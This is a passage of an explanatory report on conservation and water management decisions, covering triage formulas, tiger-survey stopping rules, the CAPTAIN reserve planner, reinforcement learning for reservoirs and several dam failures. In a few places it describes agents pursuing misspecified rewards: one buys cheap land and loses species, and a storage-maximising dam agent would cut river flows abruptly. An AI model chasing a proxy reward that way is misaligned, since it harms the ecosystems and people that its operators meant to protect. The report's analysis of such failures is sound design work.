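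Nobody had bred this species in captivity and the captured bats might have died, so caution had seemed sensible, but the risk to the species grew with every year of delay. Capturing 20 bats would have put 5 per cent of a population of 400 at risk, but all of a population of 20. Managers also did not need to know the cause of the decline before starting a captive colony, which would have been useful whatever the cause. More surveys could confirm that the bat was disappearing, but they were unlikely to weaken the case for capture.

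In a 2012 paper, the ecologist Tara Martin and colleagues contrasted the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species close to extinction. Managers had moved quickly to bring more wild parrots into captivity. The researchers attributed much of the difference to governance, and argued that someone must have the authority to decide while there is still time to act. A monitoring programme would help that person more if it set in advance the count at which capture begins.

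### Upper and lower limits in Kruger

Kruger National Park in South Africa has a working rule for leaving nature alone most of the time. Until the 1990s, its managers tried to hold the park in a stable state. They built dams to water the wildlife, culled predators or prey to reach an ideal balance, and burned the land on a regular schedule. Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025), in *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*, describe how the park replaced this approach with "thresholds of potential concern".

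Each threshold is an upper or lower limit for one ecological indicator. Managers accept variation between the two limits, so an indicator that stays within them gives no reason to intervene. When it crosses a limit, managers act, investigate further or do both, and they revise the limits as they learn more. If they accept tree cover between 20 and 50 per cent in one part of a savanna, a fall from 45 to 30 per cent would not trigger a response, although a manager aiming for exactly 40 per cent would have intervened twice.

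The limits resemble a decision threshold, but nobody has to work out the best action for each indicator value in advance, so they are easier to set where no trustworthy model exists. They also leave more to the judgement of the people who respond. An automated system would need some other way to choose its action once an indicator crossed a limit.

The park's agency found it overwhelming to set and use thresholds for every issue, and Roux and colleagues recommend choosing carefully which objectives need them. False alarms are one likely difficulty. If a park tracks 50 independent indicators and each strays outside its limits by chance in 5 per cent of years, managers will face an average of 2.5 false alarms a year. Automated monitoring would make it easier to track hundreds of indicators, which would produce many more false alarms.

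Roux and colleagues have worked in these programmes themselves. Their case study is about how people planned and learned, so it offers little evidence on whether the park's wildlife and vegetation did better under the new approach. It reports that the process produced a legitimate outcome in a bitter debate over elephants, though it did not reconcile everyone's values.

### Hunger in the Oostvaardersplassen

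Managers of the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch reserve of about 5,600 hectares on land reclaimed in the 1960s, took restraint much further. They introduced cattle, horses and red deer in the 1980s and 1990s and then let the food supply limit the animals' numbers. They always intervened to some extent, because rangers shot animals that looked unlikely to survive the winter, to spare them from starving.

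About 5,200 large grazers entered the winter of 2017–18, and about 1,900 were alive in spring. Rangers shot roughly nine in ten of the animals that died. Protesters threw hay over the fences, and the provincial government had the animals fed. A committee then advised keeping the number of large grazers below about 1,500, and the province changed its policy that year.

Supporters of the old approach pointed out that hunger also limits wild herds elsewhere and that carcasses feed other animals. But the reserve was fenced, so the grazers could not leave to find food, and it had no wolves to hunt them. People had created those conditions, which weakens the claim that the winter's deaths were natural variation. The heavy grazing had also destroyed trees and shrubs and reduced habitat for some birds. Holling and Meffe's Golden Rule gives little guidance here, because nobody can observe the natural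 range of variation on land that was recently under water.

The old policy also had no upper limit on the herds. A limit like Kruger's could have prompted a decision in autumn, when managers could still have reduced the herds before animals starved. An AI system penalised only for changing what would have happened without it probably would not have intervened either, because the deaths would have been part of its baseline.

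### When to wait and when to move

Restraint and speed suit different circumstances, and a manager can check most of them before knowing exactly how the ecosystem works.

| Question | Favours restraint | Favours speed |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the action? | No, as with releasing a new species | Yes, as with closing a fishery for a season |
| What happens during the delay? | The ecosystem is stable or recovering | A population is shrinking or a threat is spreading |
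| Could new information change the decision? | Yes, and it will arrive in time | No, or only after the opportunity has gone |
| Has the ecosystem coped with such variation before? | Yes, without lasting harm | No, or it is smaller or more enclosed now |
| Does the model include the species that might react? | No, and managers can still study them | Yes, or the action is safe whichever way they react |

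The answers can conflict. For example, an invasive species may be spreading quickly when the only effective response is irreversible. The manager then has to compare the expected losses, as in the insect example. The answers also change over time, as they did within a week at the Grand Canyon, so a decision to hold back should specify a date or a measurement that will trigger a review.

A partial step often leads to smaller losses than waiting or acting in full. Managers can put firefighters on standby, try a treatment on one small island, or bring a few animals into captivity while the wild population can spare them. These steps use resources, but they keep later choices open, so designers should include them among an agent's actions.

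## Deciding when to stop: conservation triage

Even small precautionary steps cost money, and conservation agencies rarely have enough for every species. In 2006, New Zealand's Department of Conservation had about 32 million New Zealand dollars a year to help some 2,000 threatened species, or about 16,000 dollars each. Dividing the money equally would probably save very few, so the department had to choose which species to fund and which would get nothing.

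Conservation triage means making that choice deliberately. The term "triage" comes from emergency medicine. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* (Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues, 2021) describes and rejects a version in which managers sort species into those that will survive without help, those that are beyond help and those that help could save, then spend the money on the last group. More recent methods give each species a score instead.

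### Ranking projects by value for money

Agencies have often ranked species by how endangered, distinctive or popular they are. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal allocation of resources among threatened species*, object that such rankings leave out what a project costs and how likely it is to work. Their Project Prioritization Protocol scores each project by

*efficiency = W × B × S / C*

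Here *W* is the weight people give the species, *B* is the benefit if the project works, *S* is the chance that it works and *C* is its cost. The agency funds projects from the top of the list until the money runs out.

Suppose an agency has $2 million and three candidates, each with a weight of 1. The benefit is the increase in the species' chance of surviving the next 50 years.

| Species | Survival without and with a successful project | Benefit | Chance of success | Cost (million dollars) | Efficiency |
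|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrub | 65% and 95% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Frog | 40% and 90% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Parrot | 10% and 90% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The agency funds the shrub and the frog for 1.6 million dollars and cannot afford the parrot, which is by far the most endangered. This prevents 0.67 extinctions on average, compared with 0.4 if the agency spent everything on the parrot.

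Now suppose the parrot is the last of its family, and people give it a weight of 3. Although the biology and the costs haven't changed, its efficiency rises to 0.60, so it gets the whole budget and the shrub and the frog get nothing.

Funding projects in rank order can also miss the best combination. With a weight of 2, the parrot project would be worth 0.8, more than the other two together. But the shrub project would still rank first, and after paying for it the agency couldn't afford the parrot project. A program that compared whole sets of projects would avoid this mistake.

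Joseph and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they applied the protocol to 32 species. The budget covered 16 projects if all species counted equally, but only 11 if more highly valued species received more weight. Discover's *Should Conservationists Allow Some Species to Die Out* reports that, in Hugh Possingham's analysis of New Zealand's threatened species, the money needed to save the North Island brown kiwi could have protected six other species.

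New Zealand's government was the first to use the protocol, and the Australian state of New South Wales later used it in its Saving our Species programme. Experts there drew up detailed management plans for 368 threatened species, and the programme ranked them by benefit, chance of success and cost. An early planning benefit was that other potential funders could use the plans too. To find out whether ranking saves more species, researchers would have to follow the ranked species for decades and compare them with similar species whose managers set priorities in another way.

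### A species that may already be gone

The efficiency score assumes that the species still exists. Many threatened animals are so hard to find that managers can go years without seeing one. Managers may then keep paying to protect a species that has died out, or give up on one that is still there.

In 2008, Iadine Chadès and colleagues treated the decision of when to stop as a POMDP, a problem in which an agent acts on a belief about a state it cannot see. The species is either present or extinct. Each year the manager can protect it, survey for it, or surrender and spend the money elsewhere. Protection lowers the risk of extinction but rarely produces a sighting. A survey will probably find the animals if they are there, but it does not protect them.

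The team applied the method to Sumatran tigers in a reserve. According to Decision Point (2008), a magazine published by the research group behind the study, the best policy is to protect the tigers for 12 years after the last sighting, then spend all the money on surveys for up to three years, and surrender if these find nothing. Any new sighting restarts the 12 years.

The estimates in a companion study help to explain this pattern. McDonald-Madden, Chades and colleagues, in *Should I Spread My Risk or Concentrate My Efforts*, put the tigers' yearly risk of local extinction at 5.8 per cent with protection and 10 per cent without. A year of surveying had a 78.2 per cent chance of detecting tigers that were present, against 0.1 per cent in a year without a survey. From these figures, the chance that the tigers are still there falls as follows:

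| Time since the last sighting | Chance that tigers remain |
|---|---|
| 6 years of protection | 70% |
| 12 years of protection | 49% |
| Then 1 survey that finds nothing | 15% |
| Then 2 surveys that find nothing | 3% |
| Then 3 surveys that find nothing | 0.6% |

Soon after a sighting, the manager is nearly sure that the tigers are present, so a survey would add little information and would leave them unprotected for a year. After 12 years without a sighting, the chance that they are still present is about even, and a survey can change the decision. Without surveys, that chance would fall below 5 per cent only after about 50 years of protection.

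The value of the tigers also affects when to stop. Looking only one year ahead, protection is worth paying for if

*b > C / (V × (p₀ − pₘ))*

where *b* is the chance that the species is still there, *C* is the yearly cost of protection, *V* is the value of keeping the species, and *p₀* and *pₘ* are the yearly extinction risks without and with protection. At the time of the companion study, managers spent about 20,000 dollars a year on protecting these tigers. If the population is worth 1 million dollars, they should protect it while the chance is above 48 per cent. If it is worth 10 million, they should continue down to about 5 per cent. The full calculation also counts later years and what surveys might reveal, but it too needs a value for the species, and Decision Point concedes that this will differ from person to person.

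Eve McDonald-Madden told the University of Queensland (2008) that managers should often keep protecting a species without a sighting for much longer than the researchers had expected. Possingham thought Australians should have kept protecting the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, from baiting and shooting for at least another 20 years.

Three surveys are enough only if they are as reliable as the model assumes. In a later study of two tiger populations, *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain*, McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues (2011) also tested a detection rate of 26 per cent. If that were the true rate and managers still stopped after three surveys that found no tigers, they would have about a 19 per cent chance of abandoning living tigers. The study also compared the POMDP policy with one that treats every unseen population as extinct.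 For species that are very hard to detect, the second policy's results were up to 90 per cent worse.

Researchers have since tried to relax the assumption that managers know these rates. A model by Jue Wang and colleagues for the Hainan gibbon, the world's rarest primate, allows the extinction and detection rates to be unknown, according to Smith School of Business. There were only 29 recorded gibbons in 2018, though others may live in unsurveyed forest nearby.

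### Choosing places instead of species

CAPTAIN, the advisory program that learns which sites to protect, also works within a budget but chooses areas of land or sea rather than species. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, trained it on simulated landscapes in which plants or animals reproduce, spread and die as human disturbance increases and the climate changes. At each step, the program can buy one block of land to protect it from further disturbance. Its reward is the total value of the species that survive to the end.

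A neural network receives a few figures for every block, such as the number of species that no existing reserve contains, the number of rare species, and the price relative to the remaining budget. It uses them to assign each block a probability of being selected. To train the network, the program makes many slightly altered copies of it, runs a whole simulation with each, and shifts the network towards the copies that scored well.

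In 250 new simulations, the trained policy saved 26 per cent more species than random selection when it received a complete survey at every step. It saved 24.9 per cent more with error-prone records that showed only which species were present, like those volunteers collect, and 20 per cent more with a perfect survey at the start and none afterwards. Repeated rough surveys were therefore more useful than a single exact one.

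The choice of reward mattered more than the quality of the surveys. When the reward was the area protected, the agent bought the cheapest blocks. It protected 27.6 per cent more land than random selection but lost 13.6 per cent more species. A government that paid for conservation by the hectare could get a similar result.

Some species died out even under the best policy. In one simulation, these were mostly species with small ranges, small populations and low or moderate tolerance of disturbance. Buying land could not have saved all of them. The reserves contained 447 species, but only 421 survived, because reserves do not stop the climate from changing.

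Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used program for planning reserves. Marxan normally looks for the cheapest set of sites that meets a target, such as a tenth of every species' range, so the researchers gave it a spending limit to make the two comparable. When both programs chose all their sites at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 per cent of the simulations and prevented 9.2 per cent more species loss on average. When both chose one site per step and CAPTAIN received new surveys, it did better in 77.2 per cent, with 18.5 per cent fewer losses. CAPTAIN had been trained in the same kind of simulation, which probably helped.

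A test with data from Madagascar removed some of that advantage. It covered 1,517 tree species found nowhere else and 22,394 squares of land, each five kilometres across. The budget allowed the programs to protect at most a tenth of the squares, and the target was to protect a tenth of each species' range. The researchers did not know how well each species tolerates disturbance, so they assigned tolerances at random and repeated the test on 50 versions of the data. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68 per cent of the versions, and Marxan did so in at most 2 per cent.

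That is a large difference on one planning task, but the test did not simulate what happened to the trees afterwards. The tree maps were predictions from habitat models rather than field records. Marxan also has a setting that favours compact reserves, which may be easier to manage, and CAPTAIN had no equivalent. CAPTAIN still outperformed Marxan when that setting was switched off.

Silvestro has since written in *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* (The Conversation) that the tool can find priorities for restoration as well as protection, using social, economic and biological data. The version that Quintero Ossa and colleagues tested on New Zealand marine data followed in 2026.

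### Whether to give up on any species

Supporters of triage argue that scarcity forces everyone to choose, a position summed up in the title of a reply to critics by Bottrill, Joseph and colleagues (2009), *Finite conservation funds mean triage is unavoidable*. They say an agency that refuses to rank its projects still leaves some species without money, but hides the reasons. Spending heavily on one species also leaves less for others. Leah Gerber calculated that American agencies were spending more than the recovery plans called for on 50 species whose numbers kept falling, and that the excess could have fully funded more than 180 others.

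Critics reply that the budget is a political choice. Wiedenfeld and colleagues cite estimates that the world was spending about 21.5 billion dollars a year on conservation and needed 76.1 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of the world economy. New organisations have also brought new money to conservation. *Conservation Triage Falls Short Because Conservation Is Not Like Emergency Medicine* (Vucetich, Nelson and Bruskotter, 2017) points out that paramedics at an accident must work with what they have for a few minutes, while a nation has years to decide to spend more.

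Critics of triage accept that a single agency or charity has to allocate a limited sum this year, but they worry that the language of triage undermines the agency's efforts to persuade the public to provide more. Buckley (2016), in *Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation*, uses game theory to argue that when one conservationist endorses triage, developers can claim that any species is expendable. The size of this effect is hard to know. A ranked list can also support a request for money by showing what the next million dollars would buy.

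The formula's estimates are another weak point, especially the chance of success. In the three-species example, if the parrot project's true chance of success were 85 per cent instead of the estimated 50, funding it alone would save slightly more than funding the other two. Experts could easily be wrong by that much about a bird that nobody has bred before. Wiedenfeld and colleagues describe species that recovered from very few animals. The Española giant tortoise was down to 15 animals in 1974 and now numbers more than 1,500. Biologists had presumed the Lord Howe Island stick insect extinct for 80 years before finding 24 in 2001, and zoos have since bred more than 14,500.

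These cases prove that a tiny population can recover, but not how often, since they were chosen because they succeeded. *Ethics of Conservation Triage* (Wilson and Law, 2016) makes a more useful point for estimating *S*. Ten surviving animals may mean something very different for a long-lived bog turtle than for a pygmy rabbit, so a single cut-off for all species would be a mistake.

Officials can also use the formula as an excuse. In 2016 the United States Fish and Wildlife Service shifted effort away from the wild population of red wolves, citing the efficient use of its resources. Vucetich and colleagues say the agency never shared an analysis of that efficiency with the public, and they suspect the real reason was opposition from landowners and state governments. In Alberta, one analysis estimated that protecting caribou habitat would cost more than 100 billion dollars, mostly in income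 forgone by the oil and timber industries, while killing wolves would cost tens of millions. The province used this analysis to justify wolf control without habitat protection, although most people familiar with the problem think the caribou need the habitat.

A supporter of triage could answer that the wolf decision did not follow the method, which requires an open calculation. The caribou case is harder to dismiss, because there was a calculation and the choice to count lost oil income in *C* largely determined its result.

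Wilson and Law argue that triage is an ethical choice even when scarcity is unavoidable, because decision theory does not determine what to maximise. An agency could give extra weight to the species in greatest need, as the people who valued the parrot at 3 did. Wiedenfeld and colleagues also accept setting priorities, but they want managers to decide which species to help first, with zero extinctions as the goal. In practice, the two approaches differ in whether an unfunded species stays on the list. Staying on the list does little for a species if the money comes too late, as it did for the Christmas Island pipistrelle.

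### Applying the rule continuously

In all these cases, people decided what to do with the ranking or the policy. A program could respond faster by recalculating the scores whenever new data arrived and reallocating the money itself. The Swiss National Science Foundation article *Sounding the alarm in time to save endangered species* describes how CAPTAIN could use aerial images and field data to reclassify a species' extinction risk as events unfold. Fires in Australia in 2020 killed large numbers of koalas within weeks, and an annual review could have come too late to help.

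But a sudden fall in a species' numbers can raise or lower its score. The fall may increase the benefit of a rescue, because the species is now in more danger, and reduce the chance that the rescue will work. If the second effect is larger, the program would withdraw money during the emergency.

Repeated scoring can also make an earlier mistake look correct. Suppose the unfunded parrot declines for five years and the chance of saving it falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Its efficiency then falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so the decision not to fund it looks better than it did at the time, even though the lack of funding caused the fall. The problem is worse after surrender, because surveys have stopped and only a chance sighting can show that the species is still there.

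Frequent reviews also create more chances for error. If a program reviews 100 species a year and each review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly ending a project, it will wrongly abandon an average of two species a year. Over 20 years, each species has about a one in three chance of losing its funding this way at least once. Stopping a captive-breeding programme by mistake can undo a decade of work, whereas continuing a project for a year too long wastes that year's money. Even correct reviews could do harm if small changes in the scores kept moving species above and below the cut-off, because few projects work with intermittent funding.

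Appeals can catch such errors. By 2011, the Fish and Wildlife Service had judged that 251 species deserved legal protection but had delayed protecting them because other species had priority. Vucetich and colleagues report that a legal settlement required it to make final decisions on all of them by 2017. People could challenge the delay because the agency had named the species and given a reason. The agent that abandoned collapsed ecosystems near a simulated tipping point gave no reasons, and its developers found the pattern only by plotting its policy.

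CAPTAIN would be even harder to challenge because its output is a map of sites to protect, and a species can lose its last habitat without appearing on any list of rejected projects. Its developers could run the simulation forward and list the species that usually die out under the recommended plan. A botanist who knew of another population of one of the listed trees could then correct the list.

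## Automated control of dams, rivers and flood barriers

A fault at a dam can cut a river's flow by more than half within minutes, sometimes with nobody at the site. River managers may therefore have no chance to correct an error before it takes effect, whereas a botanist can correct a map of proposed reserves before anyone buys the land. Automatic controls have started pumps and stopped turbines for decades, and investigators have documented cases in which an automatic threshold failed. The controls in those cases were sensors, switches and fixed rules, not trained agents, but an agent in charge of a dam would depend on the same kinds of sensors and gates.

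### What a dam operator has to balance

Leaving aside evaporation and leaks, the water in a reservoir follows a simple balance:

*next storage = storage + inflow − release*

A reservoir operator controls only how much water to release, and has to decide before knowing how much will flow in. If the operator stores too much, water goes over the top of the dam, and if they store too little, none is left for a dry summer. If the reservoir also protects a town from floods, the operator has to keep part of it empty in the rainy season, which leaves less room to store water for farms. A forecast helps only if it arrives early enough for the operator to make room by releasing water.

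The river below a dam needs a minimum flow, and that flow has to change slowly. When the water drops quickly, young fish in the shallows are stranded in isolated pools or on bare gravel, and nests dry out with eggs in them. *Literature review* (Crew, Keatley and Phelps, 2016) lists rapid changes in flow among the four main risks to fish passing hydropower plants. Regulators therefore often limit the ramping rate, which is how fast a release may change. The licence for Hebgen Dam in Montana, for example, limits changes to 10 per cent a day and requires at least 17 cubic metres per second at a gauge downstream. The safe rate depends on the riverbed and the season. Metro Vancouver's *Capilano River Fish Stranding Study* describes ramping tests during the weeks of greatest risk, when newly hatched fish are in the river.

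Lowering a dam's release gradually uses up water. Suppose an operator has been releasing 40 cubic metres per second to make room for a storm, and the storm misses. An agent rewarded only for stored water would cut the release to 10 at once, because that saves the most water. Cutting it by 10 per cent a day would take two weeks and release about 12 million cubic metres more.

### Reservoir control by reinforcement learning

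Engineers have long calculated water release rules by stochastic dynamic programming, the method that solved the hypothetical wetland problem, and they face the same rapid growth in the number of states. *Tree-based reinforcement learning for optimal water reservoir operation* (Castelletti, Galelli and colleagues, 2010) addressed this with fitted Q-iteration, a form of RL.

The program starts with a list of steps, each recording the state of the reservoir, the release, the reward and the next state. It fits decision trees to the rewards. Each tree groups the steps by questions such as whether the reservoir is more than 60 per cent full, and gives every step in a group the same estimate. The program then updates each estimate much as the fishery agent's critic did, by adding the step's reward to the discounted value of the best option from the next state. It fits the trees again and repeats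 until the estimates settle.

The trees fill in values between the states on the list, so the modeller can use a coarser grid. With five levels per variable instead of 20, six variables give 15,625 states instead of 64 million. The program also learns from a stored list, so it never has to experiment on a real dam. However, it can't evaluate releases unlike any on the list.

Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli, in *Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems*, extended fitted Q-iteration to several objectives. The usual approach was to fix the weights on objectives such as irrigation and flood protection, solve that problem, and start again for each new set of weights. Seeing many trade-offs together is useful where people dispute the weights, as they do on the Tallapoosa River. *A state-of-the-art review of optimal reservoir control for managing conflicting demands*,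 by Giuliani, Lamontagne and colleagues (2021), concluded that simulation-based methods make it easier to pose realistic problems and handle uncertainty.

Newer agents use neural networks. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) includes a simulated dam whose agent must meet daily water demand without letting the reservoir overflow. An agent trained with PPO, the algorithm used for the walleye policies, avoided overflows much better than four simple rules. The rules were a weak baseline, though, because none of them used the water level, which any human operator would check first. One released a random amount, two always released a fixed amount, and the fourth followed recent demand.

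*DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) trained an agent to plan storage in a chain of hydropower reservoirs for profit on the electricity market. The operators of one such chain keep storage within a range that changes with the season, and keep it low in the wet months from November to January. The designers built that range into the training, using an idea from a video game in which a spaceship flies through an uneven tunnel without touching the walls. The agent's plans therefore reflect the operators' experience of the seasons, including any mistakes in it.

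Where an exact or near-exact answer exists, researchers can check an agent against it, as they did for fisheries. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) did this for two simulated reservoirs, where water released from the upper one flows into the lower. The study also reports that, in an earlier experiment, imposing conditions at the edge of the permitted range could drive the policy to that edge and trap it there for much of the training. This did not happen in the reservoir experiments, where the reward included a logarithmic penalty at the boundary. Such a penalty grows steeply as the water approaches a limit, which gives the agent an incentive to move away before reaching it.

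*State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to trade electricity with a small pumped-storage plant, which pumps water uphill when power is cheap and releases it when power is expensive. Each hour the agent pumps at full rate, releases at full rate or holds. The study compares its profit with the best possible result given perfect knowledge of future prices. Because of losses in the simulated plant, storing power pays only if the later price is at least 1.39 times the earlier one. The reward includes only money, so if the plant discharged into a river, nothing in the reward would discourage the agent from switching the flow fully on or off within an hour.

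*Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design that limits what the learned part can do. An ordinary controller meets the plant's commitments to the grid, and a learning agent adds a small correction to reduce wear. The correction is always small enough for the ordinary controller to absorb, so engineers can guarantee worst-case performance whatever the agent learns. The guarantee covers electricity commitments, and a similar guarantee for fish would require a ramping limit in the ordinary controller.

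These agents learned in reservoir models, and a high score in a model is not evidence that an agent can run a real dam. Operators at Lake Mendocino in California have stored more water by using forecasts, without a trained agent.

### A forecast replaces a fixed limit at Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, the reservoir behind Coyote Valley Dam north of San Francisco, can hold about 144 million cubic metres of water and is mainly for flood control. For some 60 years, the operating manual required releases whenever winter storage rose above about 84 million cubic metres, according to Petaluma360's *Lake Mendocino gets more water under new dam operating rules*. This limit applied whether or not a storm was coming.

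Releasing water to make room for storms could leave reservoirs short in dry years. Maven's Notebook's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* describes two large storms a week apart early in one season. Operators then followed the manual and released water from the lake to make room for more. The year became one of the driest on record, and the lake was very low by the end of the season.

The revised manual lets the US Army Corps of Engineers keep up to 14 million cubic metres more water in the flood space when forecasts indicate that this is safe. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a public notice about the change, specifies five-day streamflow forecasts from the National Weather Service and leaves full control with the human operators. The new rule does not use an RL agent.

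Operators can store only as much extra water as they can safely release within the forecast period. To empty the extra 14 million cubic metres in five days, they must release an average of 33 cubic metres per second more than flows in. If the river downstream could safely take only half of that additional release, they would need either ten days' warning or half the extra storage.

In *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*, Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues describe a way to base reservoir releases on an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one way the weather might develop. Suppose there are 60 equally likely forecasts, and operators accept a 10 per cent chance of exceeding a storage limit. If nine forecasts exceed it, the chance is 15 per cent, so operators release enough water to bring at least three of the nine back under the limit. The size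 of the release therefore takes account of the forecast's uncertainty, which a single forecast would not show.

The Corps changed the manual only after the method had passed several tests. Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports that researchers first ran virtual trials with past forecasts, and operators then used the method under temporary permission in a wet year and a dry one. The partners' report, Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, did not cover everything the Corps requires for a new manual, and the new manual followed five years later. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* now lists the method as permanent at Lake Mendocino and temporary at nearby Lake Sonoma.

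In April 2026 the lake held about 104 million cubic metres. Without the new procedures it would have held less than 84 million, according to an engineer quoted in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026). The second figure is calculated, but it is fairly safe because the inflow is known and the old rule is simple to apply. The lake also supplies habitat for three kinds of endangered salmon downstream. Whether they benefit from the extra 20 million or so cubic metres depends on when operators release the water.

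### Taum Sauk and the reading that was too low

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir and later lets it run back down through turbines. In 2005 the upper reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water, so only the control system kept the pumps from overfilling it. Early on 14 December that year, water went over the wall, the rock embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

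*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), a report by an independent panel, traced the failure to incorrect water-level readings. Pressure sensors in a plastic pipe deep in the reservoir measured the weight of the water above them. The owner, AmerenUE, had fitted a new liner in 2004 to stop leaks and did not want to drill through it, so nothing anchored the pipe firmly to the wall. Currents from the pumps bent the pipe and pulled the sensors upwards. With less water above them, the sensors read too low.

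A controller was supposed to stop the pumps at fixed readings. If it failed, two electrical probes near the top of the wall were supposed to stop them when both got wet. Compared with the lowest point of the wall, the levels were:

| Level | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 0.9 m below |
| Reading when pumping ended | 1.0 m below |
| Lower backup probe | about 0.1 m above |
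| Upper backup probe | about 0.2 m above |
| Water when pumping ended (estimate) | 0.1 to 0.2 m above |

The automatic stop left a margin of 0.9 metres, but the water level reading was more than 1.1 metres too low. Water was already running over the wall when an operator in a remote control centre stopped the last pump by hand, just before the automatic stop would have done so. The backup probes could not have prevented this, because water would overflow at the wall's low point before it reached either of them. According to an employee's email, one reason for placing the probes that high was to stop ordinary waves from setting off false alarms.

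The staff had known for months that something was wrong. On 27 September, two of them were surprised to find the water within ten centimetres of the top of the wall. They removed one sensor from the average and raised the displayed level by 12 centimetres. In October, after staff noticed that the pipe had moved, the company lowered the automatic stops by 0.6 metres, but these corrections were fixed and the error kept growing.

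Two other checks could have caught the error. A pressure gauge in the power plant indicated the level of the upper reservoir when the machines were idle. It had agreed closely with the reservoir sensors the previous winter, but on 13 December it read 1.3 metres higher. That evening, both pumps ran for 12 minutes, which should have raised the level by about 0.6 metres, but the displayed level stayed the same. A few lines of code comparing the pumped volume with the change in level could have raised an alarm that night.

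The company also had a financial reason to be less cautious. The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* says that nobody was on site to watch the nightly filling and that the company filled the reservoir as high as possible because each extra foot of water produced profitable electricity. The plant's superintendent told investigators that he felt pressure from his bosses after he ordered a slightly lower level.

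Barr (2009), in *Effects of the Upper Taum Sauk Reservoir Embankment Breach*, reports that about 5.7 million cubic metres of water poured through a state park into the East Fork of the Black River and left enormous amounts of rock and soil there. No learning system was involved, but a trained agent relying on the same average reading would probably have kept pumping too. If its reward was electricity sales, it would have had the same incentive to fill the reservoir to the top.

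### A broken gate at Hebgen Dam

At about 2 a.m. on 30 November 2021, a coupling broke on a gate at Hebgen Dam, and the gate dropped to a nearly closed position. Flow in the Madison River just below the dam fell from 18.3 to 7.9 cubic metres per second within 15 minutes. At the licensed rate of 10 per cent a day, that drop would have taken eight days. Explore Big Sky reports that the gate restricted the river for 46 hours.

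The operator, NorthWestern Energy, did not notice the break at first because it was below the monitoring instruments. An angler raised the alarm, according to the Daily Montanan (2022). An alarm on the river's flow might have caught the fault sooner. A gate sensor can show the state of the machinery above the break even when the flow in the river doesn't match it. The failure was mechanical and involved no automatic decision or learning system.

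The drop exposed brown trout nests along the river's edges and stranded adult and young fish in side channels. In the first year of monitoring, the state wildlife agency found brown trout hatched that year in 90 per cent of the 20 side channels it surveyed in June and 95 per cent in July (NorthWestern Energy, 2022). NorthWestern Energy provisionally concluded that the accident had not wiped out a whole generation.

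The survey supports that conclusion but could not measure the loss. Crews stopped searching a channel once they had found one fish of each species and age group, so a channel with a few survivors counted the same as a crowded one. Brown trout of every age were below their 20-year average, but two-year-olds had been below average since 2018, so the accident was not the only possible cause. Fish that were eggs in the gravel that night would not enter the main population survey until 2023.

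Other sudden drops may expose only a small part of a population. In February 2026, a pipe burst at a powerhouse on California's Yuba River. The water agency estimated that the outage could have dried out about 0.5 per cent of the year's autumn-run Chinook salmon nests and 1.2 per cent of steelhead nests upstream of one dam, according to The Sacramento Bee's *Yuba Water reports salmon and steelhead habitat affected during pipe rupture* (2026).

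### A shutdown that worked as designed

An automatic system in Maine harmed a river while meeting its target. On 27 July 2026, a wooden support failed and a power line came down. The turbines at McKay Station, on the West Branch of the Penobscot River, had nowhere to send their electricity and shut down automatically. Bard reports in *Thousands of fish may have died in Penobscot River dam shutdown* that the flow fell almost instantly from about 68 to 13 cubic metres per second and stayed there for more than two hours.

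A second automatic system then maintained the minimum flow and, according to the company, "operated as designed". The station's federal licence requires 57 to 65 cubic metres per second on summer days, but only 11 when the generating units are out of service. Bard reports in *Dam operator says Penobscot River flows met federal requirements during outage* that the company says it met these requirements. The sensors and controls may therefore have been accurate. The problem was that people had set the minimum flow for outages far too low to keep the edges of the river under water.

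Two people searched about 90 metres of shoreline for an hour and a half and found 39 dead fish, including brook trout and landlocked salmon. The true number is probably much larger, because they searched only a tiny part of the river. Neal Hagstrom, a retired fisheries biologist, made a preliminary estimate that 3,800 to 7,700 young salmon had died. Hagstrom based it on a test in October 2022, when the operator deliberately cut the flow to 14 cubic metres per second. Observers recorded about 450 stranded fish in that test, and the operator thought roughly half of them died. Hagstrom's estimate is at least 17 times the estimated deaths in the test, so it depends heavily on assumptions about fish that nobody counted.

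The 2022 test was the missed check in this case. It simulated exactly this kind of shutdown, and On The Water's *Brookfield Dam Empties West Branch of Penobscot River* reports that stranded fish were found in seven stretches of the river. In 2023, lightning damage caused another shutdown, and the flow fell even lower, to about 3 cubic metres per second. The lower minimum flow for outages was still in force three years later.

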